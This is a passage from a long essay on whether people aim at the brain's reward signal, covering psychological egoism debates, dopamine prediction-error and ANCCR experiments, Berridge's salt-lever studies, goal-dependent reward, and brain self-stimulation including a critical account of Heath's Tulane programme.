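Feinberg develops the argument with a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in a swamp. Lincoln stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out and said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs. Pleasure may follow every successful action without being the purpose of the action. Feinberg takes an example from William James, in which an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

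Feinberg also thinks hedonists confuse two meanings of "pleasure". The word can mean a pleasant sensation, like that of a hot bath, but he considers it obvious that people often act for other things. It can also mean the satisfaction of getting what one wanted. If people wanted only that, each desire would be for the satisfaction of another desire, without end, so they must want something else for there to be anything to satisfy.

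Butler's argument is less convincing when applied to the reward signal. A child who has never eaten candy gets a large reward from her first piece without having wanted candy before. The reward produces the desire, whereas in Butler's account the desire comes first. His account fits Lincoln's peace of mind better, and it would also fit food if Juechems and Summerfield are right that the brain computes reward from progress towards something already wanted.

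The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson raised a more general objection in *Unto Others* (1998). They accept that a person who enjoys a meal wanted food, but they ask why she wanted it. A hedonist can answer with this chain of causes:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's first three steps are all true of this person, yet her desire for food is instrumental. Lincoln's desire to help may also have been instrumental. The sow's noise may have bothered him the way a car alarm bothers someone who gets out of bed to silence it without caring about the car. Butler's argument shows that hedonists can't prove their view simply by pointing to the pleasure that follows a good deed, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false.

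### An addict who helps people

Sober and Wilson compare people who help because it feels good with a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others. Nobody would call the addict an altruist, and Sober and Wilson see no important difference if the high comes from the helper's own brain.

Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, argues that there is a difference between acting to get a reward and having a desire that produces one. An addict might help because he believes that helping will get him heroin. Barry wants his father to be healthy and gets a warm feeling from wanting it, though he may never have noticed the connection. His father's health is not a way of getting the feeling, since it would do nothing for Barry if he didn't already care. The desire causes the feeling, but this doesn't show what Barry is aiming at.

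An egoist can reply that Barry also wants to keep caring about his father because caring feels good. Brunero objects that any desire about one's own desires is automatically about oneself, so egoism would then be true by definition. This part of his argument is weaker, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a desire as egoistic only if it concerns one's own benefit, and a man might want to become more patient purely for his father's sake. One could also test the egoist's reply by offering Barry the same warm feeling without the concern. If he cares only because of the feeling, he should not object.

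### Which kind of parent evolution would favour

Sober and Wilson thought evolution could help where Butler's argument had failed. Human children need years of care, so natural selection must have given parents desires that reliably produce it. A parent might care for her child because she wants the child's welfare for its own sake, or because the child's troubles make her feel bad and she wants only to feel good and avoid feeling bad. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that either motive was less available to natural selection or used more energy. They argued that wanting the child's welfare for its own sake was more reliable, and that parents therefore probably evolved to have this desire as well as a concern for their own feelings.

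Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, describes how a hedonistic parent might reason. She might believe that she will feel bad later unless she helps now, or she might already feel bad and believe that helping will stop it. Either way, her desire to help depends on a belief about her own feelings.

Sober and Wilson say that such a parent could fail because her child's distress might not always cause her pain, or might not cause enough to outweigh the pleasures of ice cream and massages. Stich replies that fear has the same weaknesses. Seeing a tiger has to cause much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away, and natural selection made it do so. Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are safer than one. If each failed one time in ten, independently of the other, both would fail only one time in a hundred. But a backup has drawbacks,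 and evolution doesn't always provide one. Humans, for example, have no second heart to take over if the first is damaged.

Stich takes a fourth argument more seriously. The hedonistic parent helps her child because she believes that helping will make her feel better. She may lose that belief if she helps and still feels bad, or if a friend convinces her that a walk would cheer her up more, and then she has no reason to help. A parent who wants her child to be well for its own sake doesn't need the belief to have a reason to help.

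Stich answers that the parent's mind might represent the connection between helping and feeling better in a form that evidence can't easily change. Similarly, speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and false theories about those rules don't change how they speak. If a parent's expectation of relief were equally hard to change, she would help as reliably as a parent with direct concern for her child, though her desire to help would still be instrumental. Stich doesn't claim that parents are like this, only that the evolutionary argument hasn't ruled it out. He later argued in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* that even if altruism exists, evolution alone may not explain it.

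Brunero's objection is simpler. A parent could always do what she thinks is best for her child, but only because doing so makes her feel good. Natural selection responds to behaviour, so it can't favour a parent who cares about her child for the child's own sake over this one if they behave identically. If the two parents would behave differently in some situation, psychologists could look for the difference directly, and Sober and Wilson would have less need of an evolutionary argument.

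### Sympathy and approval as rewards

In his account of planning and desire, Byrnes distinguishes what trains a person from what she wants. He has also proposed a way in which other people's welfare could itself be rewarding. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he describes Sympathy Reward, which is positive when a friend seems happy and negative when a friend seems to be suffering. He hypothesises that it comes from a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

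Sympathy Reward doesn't require the friend to be present. Byrnes explains why with the example of a large spider. If only the sight of the spider caused negative reward, a person could end it by closing her eyes. On his account, the brain learns to treat the thought of a nearby spider like the sight of one, so the thought produces negative reward too. In the same way, believing that a distant friend is in pain can be unpleasant.

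Approval Reward depends on what other people think of us. According to Byrnes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one seems pleased or displeased with the other. It also occurs when a person only imagines what her friends would think, so she can feel proud of a good deed that nobody saw. Byrnes thinks that someone saving for a car is usually getting a reward already, because she is proud of her progress, even though she may seem to be putting up with an unpleasant present for a later reward.

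Byrnes applied this idea to torture in an online exchange. The other participant suggested that a prisoner seeking reward would reveal a secret to stop the pain. Byrnes disagreed, because social rewards are real rewards, and keeping the secret brings them through the prisoner's drive to feel liked and admired. Whether the prisoner talks depends on whether the pain outweighs the social rewards.

This doesn't make Byrnes an egoist, because he thinks rewards can leave a person wanting something as an end in itself. The prisoner may simply want his comrades to live. Social rewards could have taught him to want this, and could support the desire while he is in pain, even if he never aims at those rewards.

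Byrnes's account also complicates Sober and Wilson's argument, because he holds that people unlearn a desire when it stops predicting reward. If so, even a parent who wants her child's welfare for its own sake needs continuing rewards to keep wanting it, so direct concern isn't as independent of her feelings as they supposed. But the two parents would still respond differently to a pill that removed their distress. The hedonistic parent would have a reason to take it and leave the child, while the parent with direct concern would see at once that the child would still be ill.

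### An explanation that fits every choice

Suppose an hour of torture reduces the prisoner's reward by 30 points. If he keeps silent, one can say that his comrades' admiration was worth more than 30 points to him, and if he talks, that it was worth less. The claim that he maximises reward fits either outcome, so it doesn't predict what he will do.

We can define a reward that fits any behaviour, not just a soldier's sacrifice. Given a complete record of a woman's choices, we can assign a reward of 1 to everything she did and 0 to everything she could have done instead. She then counts as a perfect maximiser whether she spent her life gambling or nursing the sick, but the reward function contains only what we already knew about her behaviour.

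The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint about egoists from Feinberg. He suspected that they would accept no conceivable behaviour as evidence against their view, in which case they had merely redefined "selfish". The encyclopedia replies that an untestable claim may still be true, and that the opposing view is just as hard to test because it allows for both selfish and unselfish motives. It adds that egoists can say what would refute their view, namely an ultimate desire for something other than one's own benefit. This last reply works only if there is some way to detect ultimate desires without assuming that egoism is true.

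Byrnes's account is stronger than a reward function made up afterwards, because it concerns signals that a brain either produces or doesn't. It also has consequences one could check. Since Sympathy Reward depends on how a friend seems to be doing, people should be tempted to look away from suffering, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. People do sometimes look away, and Byrnes finds it more puzzling that they don't always. His possible explanations include Approval Reward, anxiety that holds their attention, and other social drives such as love. Each may well be right, but with so many drives available, the account could explain almost any response to a suffering friend. To make a prediction, one would have to measure the strength of each drive in one situation and use the same values in another.

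In the torture exchange, the other participant asked why people don't form groups and admire each other all day. Byrnes answered that admiration is more rewarding when it comes from people who seem important, and less rewarding once we can take it for granted. An experimenter could test the second claim by varying how certain people are of someone's good opinion.

### Causes, aims and descriptions

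The sceptic's reply seems hard to answer partly because "she did it for the reward" can mean three things when said of, for example, a nurse who stays with a frightened patient after her shift.

Reward may have caused her desire. Perhaps patients' relief was rewarding early in her career, so she came to want them to be calm. That would not settle what she wants now. People may want water only because their ancestors survived by drinking it, but they still want water, not the survival of their genes.

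Reward may instead be what she wants. In that case she stays in order to have the good feeling, or to set off the signal, and the patient's calm is a means to it. Hedonists claim this is so, and it must be true if she is aiming at the signal.

Finally, reward may be only an observer's way of describing her choice. The observer sees that she stayed and concludes that staying had the higher value, which adds nothing to the fact that she stayed.

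The sceptic usually starts by describing every motive as a desire for reward, in a sense nobody can refute, and ends with a claim about what people want. It is a similar mistake to conclude that a desire is for reward because reward caused it. This mistake is more tempting, because reward may go on supporting a desire long after creating it. A nurse might stop caring about patients if she felt nothing for years when their suffering eased. Her desire could still be about the patients, just as her belief that a bakery opens at eight is about the bakery rather than her evidence, even though she would drop that belief if she kept finding the bakery shut.

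Some philosophers still think the origin of a desire matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a proposal by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, who count a desire for another person's welfare as altruistic even if reward created it. They call this "non-classical" altruism, since the person has the desire only because they have benefited from it. This distinction helps classify motives, but it doesn't imply that the nurse is after a reward.

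### Which of these an experiment can test

Experiments can test claims about content by separating the outcome a person seems to want from the reward she is supposed to be after. If the nurse only wants to stop feeling distressed, she should leave when leaving would end the distress as well as helping would. Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy use this method. Each experiment can rule out only the reward it controls for, so an egoist can propose another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Batson's experiments haven't excluded fear of divine punishment, for example. It also notes that people may help out of habit or because they want to follow a social norm. These possibilities matter for whether altruism exists, but they matter less here, because someone who ultimately wants to follow a norm isn't aiming at the reward signal either.

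Testing whether reward causes and sustains a desire requires a different experiment, in which the reward is withdrawn. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote suggested that behaviourist psychology might support egoism. On the theory he discussed, a desire to help would disappear if basic rewards such as food stopped following it, which would show that the desire had been instrumental. But Byrnes's account also predicts that a desire would fade without reward, even if the person had wanted the other's welfare for its own sake. Fading would therefore be evidence about what caused the desire, not what the desire was for. If the desire lasted, it might not depend on those rewards, but an experimenter would still have to rule out habit and continuing social rewards.

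No experiment can test a description that someone adjusts after every choice to fit it. An experiment could in principle test the claim that people choose whatever produces the most reward in their brains, because that claim is about a brain signal. But researchers can't measure the reward from an option that a person didn't take, so they would have to estimate it from other occasions or other people.

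Even a reliable measurement of the signal wouldn't show that people want it. In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued that people ultimately desire "internal reward events" because they find them satisfying in themselves. Her evidence came mainly from rats and suggested that the brain's reward centre was also its pleasure centre, although she called the idea highly speculative. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder replied in 2004 that Kent Berridge's later experiments had separated the motivation to get something from the pleasure of having it. If he is right, activity in the reward circuit alone can't show that someone was acting for pleasure.

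## What reward circuits respond to

Neuroscientists have recorded from the brain's reward circuits for decades and have found several signals. Some track surprise, others depend on bodily need, and a person can change at least one of them just by adopting a new goal. Anyone who claims that people maximise the reward signal should be able to identify which signal they mean.

### What each method measures

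One way to study reward circuits is to lower a fine electrode into an animal's midbrain and count the electrical spikes that a single neuron fires. Schultz (2015), who has done this in monkeys for many years, describes recording from thousands of neurons, one at a time, in brains that contain more than two billion. The method shows the exact timing of a response, but not how much dopamine the neuron releases at the far end of its fibres or what the neurons around it are doing.

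A second method measures the dopamine itself. Researchers give a mouse a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, then measure the glow through an optical fibre. They usually place the fibre in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives input from many dopamine neurons. The method detects changes within a fraction of a second, but only in one small region.

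Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in large groups of cells. It is slow and doesn't identify any chemical, but there is some evidence that it can stand in for a measure of dopamine. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes a study that combined fMRI with a radioactive tracer for dopamine while people played for money. Activity in the midbrain and striatum correlated with dopamine release in the accumbens. But *Multiple value signals in dopaminergic midbrain and their role in avoidance contexts* notes that fMRI and recordings from single neurons sometimes give different results for punishment. Some single neurons fire more after unexpected punishments as well as unexpected rewards. In fMRI studies, large losses of money reduced activity in the same region,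 while stronger pain increased it. A "reward-like" response in a scanner is therefore weaker evidence of reward than its name suggests.

### Juice, a light and a missing drop

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined recordings from monkeys with the theory of prediction errors. When a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a little fruit juice, between 55 and 80 per cent of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst. The burst was much the same for apple and juice, so it didn't indicate which reward had arrived. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth didn't cause these bursts.

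In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get juice. At first the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

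Prediction errors in the candy example behaved in much the same way, including the negative error for an empty wrapper. A burst of dopamine can't be the reward in the formula, because juice that the monkey expects is still a reward but causes no burst. In Schultz and colleagues' model, the reward is a separate input that dopamine neurons receive and compare with a forecast.

Recordings alone can't show that dopamine bursts cause learning. Dudman tested this in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. Stimulation at the time of a reward was enough to make animals start and keep seeking the reward, but stimulation could not replace a cue. In this study, at least, dopamine strengthened what came before it more than it drove the animal to act.

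### A rival account of the same bursts

Prediction errors help an animal learn forwards, from a cue to what will follow it. An animal could also learn backwards, by searching its memory for what came before an important event. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind, called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), in which dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning.

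The model converts backward knowledge into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue).

Suppose a mouse hears a tone 20 times in an hour and gets sugar water 10 times, always after a tone. Looking back from each reward, the mouse always finds a tone, so p(cue | reward) is 1. Rewards are half as common as tones, so the mouse should expect sugar after half the tones.

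The two theories agree about most classic experiments, including blocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse. If dopamine carried a prediction error, the response should have been largest for the first drops, which the mice had no reason to expect. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't needed time to discover that they liked sugar.

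In another test, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone had already peaked by the time the mice learned to lick in anticipation. When the researchers permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds, the mice soon licked later, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed. The response also persisted after the sugar stopped coming and the mice no longer licked. In a standard prediction-error model, the dopamine response depends on the same forecast that guides licking, so the response and the licking should change together.

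All eleven results fitted ANCCR better than the standard model. But the standard model depends on assumptions about how an animal divides time into separate situations, and Jeong and colleagues accept that it might fit their data under other assumptions. They argue that this flexibility makes the standard model impossible to refute at present. They measured dopamine in only one region, and their own model includes errors about how often events occur, so they haven't shown that the brain uses no prediction errors.

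Qian and colleagues later reported a result that seems to favour forward learning. An animal responds less to a cue if extra rewards start arriving without it. In their experiment, the response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when they followed a different cue. If animals learn by looking backwards from rewards, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response equally, because the original cue precedes neither. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by suggesting that animals treat the two cues as partly the same. If so, some cue still precedes every reward in the second case, which protects the original association. This may be right, but the assumption was added after the result, and Jeong and colleagues had objected to the same practice in the rival theory.

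ANCCR's developers have since found further support for it. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap. Ten rewards spread over ten hours should teach about as much as a hundred over the same time. ANCCR implies this relationship, but a fixed learning rate per reward does not. As of 2026 the dispute remains open. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies learning theory to teaching autistic people, still builds on prediction errors but includes ANCCR among the alternatives.

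In both theories, dopamine changes what an animal learns, and it doesn't have to be pleasant to do so. Events don't have to be good to trigger its release, either. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli released dopamine in the accumbens of mice, and that the response faded as the mice got used to them. Raising or lowering this response changed how well the mice later learned about the same stimuli.

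In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. Animals normally learn from this that the cue goes with the reward and that the reward is over. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons as the reward ended and the cue began, the animals learned neither. The cue hadn't become unpleasant, so a loss of value doesn't explain the result. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and don't carry value.

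### Pleasure without dopamine

A rat's face and paws give some indication of whether it is enjoying a taste. Sugar makes it stick out its tongue and lick its paws, whereas a disgusting taste makes it gape and shake its head. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used these reactions to study rats that had lost most of their dopamine, and found that the rats still showed the pleasure reactions to sweetness.

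Berridge and Robinson proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", a pull that attracts attention and effort. They distinguished this "wanting" from "liking", and concluded that dopamine doesn't make a reward pleasant. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a cue has this pull if an animal approaches it, works to get the cue alone, and tries harder for the reward when the cue appears. The smell of baking seems to work in a similar way when it draws someone into a shop who wasn't hungry a minute earlier.

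They also concluded that dopamine isn't needed for learning about rewards. This doesn't strictly conflict with the evidence for prediction errors. Stimulating dopamine neurons shows that dopamine can cause learning, but animals without dopamine might still learn by other routes.

The facial reactions are indirect evidence about pleasure, since an animal might make them without feeling anything. But they show that an animal can still react to a sweet taste after damage to the system that usually makes it seek out sweet things. Someone trying to maximise their reward signal would therefore have to choose between wanting things more strongly and enjoying them more.

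### The salt lever

Bodily need can change what an animal wants before it has any new experience to learn from. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) demonstrated this with 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played, and then a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing.

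After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains that laboratory animals almost never run short of salt, because their food contains plenty. These rats had never been in a state where intense saltiness tasted good.

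The next day the levers appeared with no water. When the rats first saw the salt lever while short of salt, they went to it within seconds, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. More than 80 per cent of them also made the tongue and paw movements that go with a pleasant taste. They were no more interested in the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active. Later that day, the salt water itself produced about 40 times as many pleasure reactions as before. Some days after their salt levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

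### Why repetition can't explain it

The learning rule from the candy example can't produce this change. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −10 by the end of training. The rule changes this value only after a prediction error, and the rats had tasted no salt water since their last training session. The lever should still be worth −10 when it next appears, and the rat should retreat. Raising the value would take several trials in which the rat tasted the salt in its new state and found it better than expected.

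Planning doesn't automatically solve the problem either. A rat might know that the lever means salt, imagine the salt and still retreat, if it judged the imagined salt by how salt had tasted in the past. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats failed this way. The rats didn't repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again while short of it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that their own rats succeeded because they met a distinctive cue, and the brain could recalculate how attractive that cue was.

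In their model, the brain adjusts the stored value each time the animal meets the cue. Leaving out later events, the cue's current pull is

r + log κ,

where r is the stored value and κ represents the present state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a stored value of −3 stays at −3. If lack of salt raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the pull becomes +2. The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever. For that, the rat must remember that this particular lever goes with saltiness, as Robinson and Berridge say.

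What people enjoy also depends on the state of their bodies. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the example of warmth, which feels better when we are cold. Byrnes's account of the salty cracker relies on the same kind of effect.

The result rules out a learner that only repeats what was rewarded, but it doesn't rule out reward maximisation, because a planner that could apply its current reward function to an imagined taste would also want salt. However, the rats' behaviour doesn't look much like careful planning. During training the salt water had arrived whatever they did, so they had nothing to gain by going to the lever and nibbling it, but the cue still drew them there.

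The experiment also poses a problem for the idea that people pursue objects because they once learned to through reward. These rats wanted salt although it had never rewarded them. They learned from experience that the lever signalled salt, but their desire for it seems to have come from an inborn response to lack of salt. This supports Christiano's suspicion that some motives don't come from reward learning.

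To see which brain areas were involved, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons, in other rats. The combination of salt hunger and the salt lever raised Fos by about 1,700 per cent in one part of the accumbens, compared with rats in a normal state. Salt hunger alone had a smaller effect. Dopamine's role is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt depending on how much the animal needed it, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens didn't reduce the appetite for salt. Wanting salt, at least, may therefore depend on more than dopamine in that region.

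### A picture becomes a reward

People can also come to respond to something that meets no bodily need. In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn from an outcome that meant nothing to them until it became their goal. The outcomes were abstract fractal images that participants had seen only once. When one of these images was the goal, participants learned from seeing it which choices were right, much as they would from a familiar reward. fMRI showed reward-like responses to the image in the brain's dopamine circuits.

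McDougle and colleagues also found signs that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a task in mind, shapes these responses. In a talk on the same work, Collins, a co-author, proposed that working memory helps define the reward function. In her example, someone who has never used Zoom can't know from experience that a successful call is rewarding, but can still learn from each failed attempt.

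Reward maximisation assumes that people choose a goal because they expect it to be rewarding, so the goal must have reward value before they adopt it. A fractal has no such value beforehand, and it produces a reward-like response because the person is already trying to get it. This fits Juechems and Summerfield's proposal that the brain computes reward from progress towards a desired state. The fractal case is also closer than the child's first candy to Butler's account of Lincoln and the pigs.

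A sceptic could reply that participants expected some other reward, such as the satisfaction of doing well or the experimenter's approval. They have received praise for completing tasks since childhood, so perhaps success at any task is now rewarding, and the image is only a sign of success. This would explain why they accepted the goal, but their response to that particular image still depended on the goal, because the same image would have meant nothing to them on another occasion.

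If reaching any goal produces a reward signal, the easiest way to get more of it would be to set trivial goals and reach them all day. People do sometimes add a finished task to a list just to cross it off, but most would find a day of this pointless. This suggests either that trivial goals yield little reward or that people aren't aiming for the signal. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by measuring reward responses to easy goals that people choose for themselves and checking whether stronger responses predict which goals they choose again.

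Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, found a similar dependence on goals in ordinary choices. Most studies ask people to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. Frömer and colleagues sometimes asked people to pick the worst one. Across three behavioural studies and one fMRI study, both choices and brain activity depended mainly on how well an option fitted the goal. Many earlier studies that reported "value" signals in the brain may therefore have measured fit with the task. But the researchers also found separate signals of expected reward, so adopting a goal didn't stop the brain from tracking reward.

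### Choosing by the ending

Even someone who wants as much reward as possible has to remember which experiences provided it. In *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) scanned 27 volunteers with fMRI to study how people do this. Participants watched gold coins of different sizes drop one by one into pots on a screen (Medical Xpress, 2020). A pot had a happy ending if the larger coins fell last.

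People gave too much weight to the later coins, so they sometimes chose the pot that held less. Suppose one pot receives coins worth 9, 7, 3 and 1, totalling 20, and another receives 2, 3, 5 and 8, totalling 18. A person who counts the last coin twice scores the first pot at 21 and the second at 26, so she picks the second, even though it holds less.

The scans suggested that her brain may have had the information it needed. Activity in the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain, tracked the overall value of a sequence quite accurately. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex, was linked to giving a lower value to sequences that got worse towards the end. The mistake seems to have come from how the two signals combined.

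This is evidence against as-if maximisation, because people ended up with less than they could have had. It doesn't show what they were aiming for, since people trying to get the most money and people trying to get the most reward signal would both make this mistake if they gave the ending too much weight in memory. It also gives some support to Herd's view that people maximise badly, though a bias in judging coins is far from explaining why a soldier would give up decades of life.

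### Which signal would people maximise?

Berridge and Aldridge use a distinction from Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues between four meanings of "utility": how good a person predicts something will be, how strongly she chooses it, how good it is when she has it, and how good she remembers it being. The coin experiment separates the last two, and the salt experiment separates the strength of a rat's choice from everything it remembered. Anyone who claims that people maximise "the reward signal" has to specify which brain quantity they mean, because people would live differently depending on which one they maximised.

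| Quantity | When it is high | What someone who maximised it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, as an input to learning | An activation condition occurs, whether or not she expected it | Return to reliable rewards however familiar they are |
| Reward prediction error | Things go better than she expected | Take a pill that painlessly erased her expectations every night |
| Causal signal in ANCCR | An event has causes worth learning | Seek out important events, including some bad ones |
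| Wanting | A cue appears when her brain and body are ready for it | Keep herself hungry and surrounded by tempting food |
| Liking | An experience is pleasant | Choose the pleasanter experience even if something else attracts her more |
| Remembered value | An experience ends well | Accept a lower total for a better ending |
| Goal-dependent response | An outcome matches her current goal | Adopt whatever goals produce the largest response for the least effort |

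If distant rewards count as much as near ones, the prediction errors in an evening add up to the evening's total reward minus what the person expected at the start. A diner who expects 10 and gets 10 has a total error of 0, while one who expects 4 and gets 10 has a total of 6. Using bad news to lower her expectations from 10 to 4 wouldn't raise the total, because the news would itself produce an error of −6. So from any given starting point, the evening with the most reward also has the largest total error. Seeking reward and seeking prediction errors lead to different choices only if she can lower her expectations without being disappointed, as the imaginary pill in the second row would allow. Someone who wanted reward itself would have no reason to take the pill.

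Defining the reward signal as whatever a learning system uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour doesn't pick out one row of the table. Dopamine bursts fit this definition well, whether they carry prediction errors or causal associations. But the theory that people maximise reward is about the total of the first quantity, the reward that goes into the calculation. Schultz and colleagues assume in their model that dopamine neurons receive this quantity from elsewhere, and recordings of the bursts don't show where it comes from. The brain may not have a single place where it adds up sweetness, warmth and a friend's approval before learning from them.

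A defender of maximisation could propose that people maximise some weighted combination of these signals. But this claim would be as hard to refute as the one about the tortured prisoner unless the defender fixed the weights before seeing people's choices.

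## Brain stimulation and addictive drugs

People can rarely activate a reward circuit without the event that normally activates it. An electrode in the brain makes this possible, and drugs such as cocaine and heroin come close. Someone who aims at the reward signal should want such a shortcut as soon as she understands it, and should give it up only to get more reward later.

### A pedal wired to the brain

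James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, found the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to send brief shocks into the brain of a freely moving rat when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. He and Peter Milner then put rats in a box with a lever that switched on the current, and reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that the rats would press it again and again with no other reward. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the current was available for three hours and then off for 30 minutes, so that the researchers could compare pressing with and without it. The effect was strongest in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus. At some other sites the rats avoided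 the current, and at many it made no difference.

Olds (1958) reports in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rats often pressed a pedal 5,000 times an hour when it stimulated the back of the hypothalamus. When the pedal did nothing, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that.

Olds wondered whether this was just a compulsion that took hold of an animal in a small box, so he made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. The rats had received no stimulation since the day before, so they must have been running towards something they remembered. In another experiment, rats had to cross an electrified grid after every three stimulations to get three more. They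 put up with far more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for food.

Whether the rats stopped wanting more stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all day. Tomasik argues that a simple learner needs boredom or diminishing returns, because without them it could keep exploiting one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst. Something like this seems to have limited the second rat's pressing, and the current in the first rat's hypothalamus may have bypassed it.

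Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let rats eat only during a short daily session, in which one lever gave food and another gave brain stimulation. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they would eventually have starved. The short session matters because a rat with food available all day could press for hours and still eat enough. Such a rat may also not be comparing the two levers at all. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, describes a "priming effect", in which a strong stimulation that has just ended drives the rat to seek the next one. Each press may therefore renew the urge to press again.

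A rat presumably doesn't know it has a reward signal. It learned that a pedal was worth reaching, as the candy example predicts for any act followed by reward. The current may also do more than deliver reward. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when researchers stimulated this part of its brain also pressed a lever at a high rate for the same stimulation. The rats often pressed even more when they had gone without food. The stimulation may have produced something like hunger and something like the reward of eating at the same time.

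### Heath's patients

People can say what stimulation feels like, but much of the human evidence comes from a programme that mistreated its patients. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began putting electrodes into people's brains in 1950. The work lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients, according to Baumeister (2000) in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, two early patients died of brain abscesses and others had seizures or infections, but Heath carried on. His team gave LSD and mescaline to patients with schizophrenia to provoke psychosis and study it, without expecting to help them. He also tested a supposed brainwashing drug on a prisoner, although he denied ever testing it on humans.

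Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man who thought about suicide every day and was confined to a psychiatric ward. Heath tried to make him heterosexual by stimulating his septal region, showing him a pornographic film and hiring a prostitute to have sex with him in the laboratory. B-19 was in a poor position to refuse because he was suicidal, confined and living in a society that taught him to be ashamed of his desires, though some accounts call him a consenting subject.

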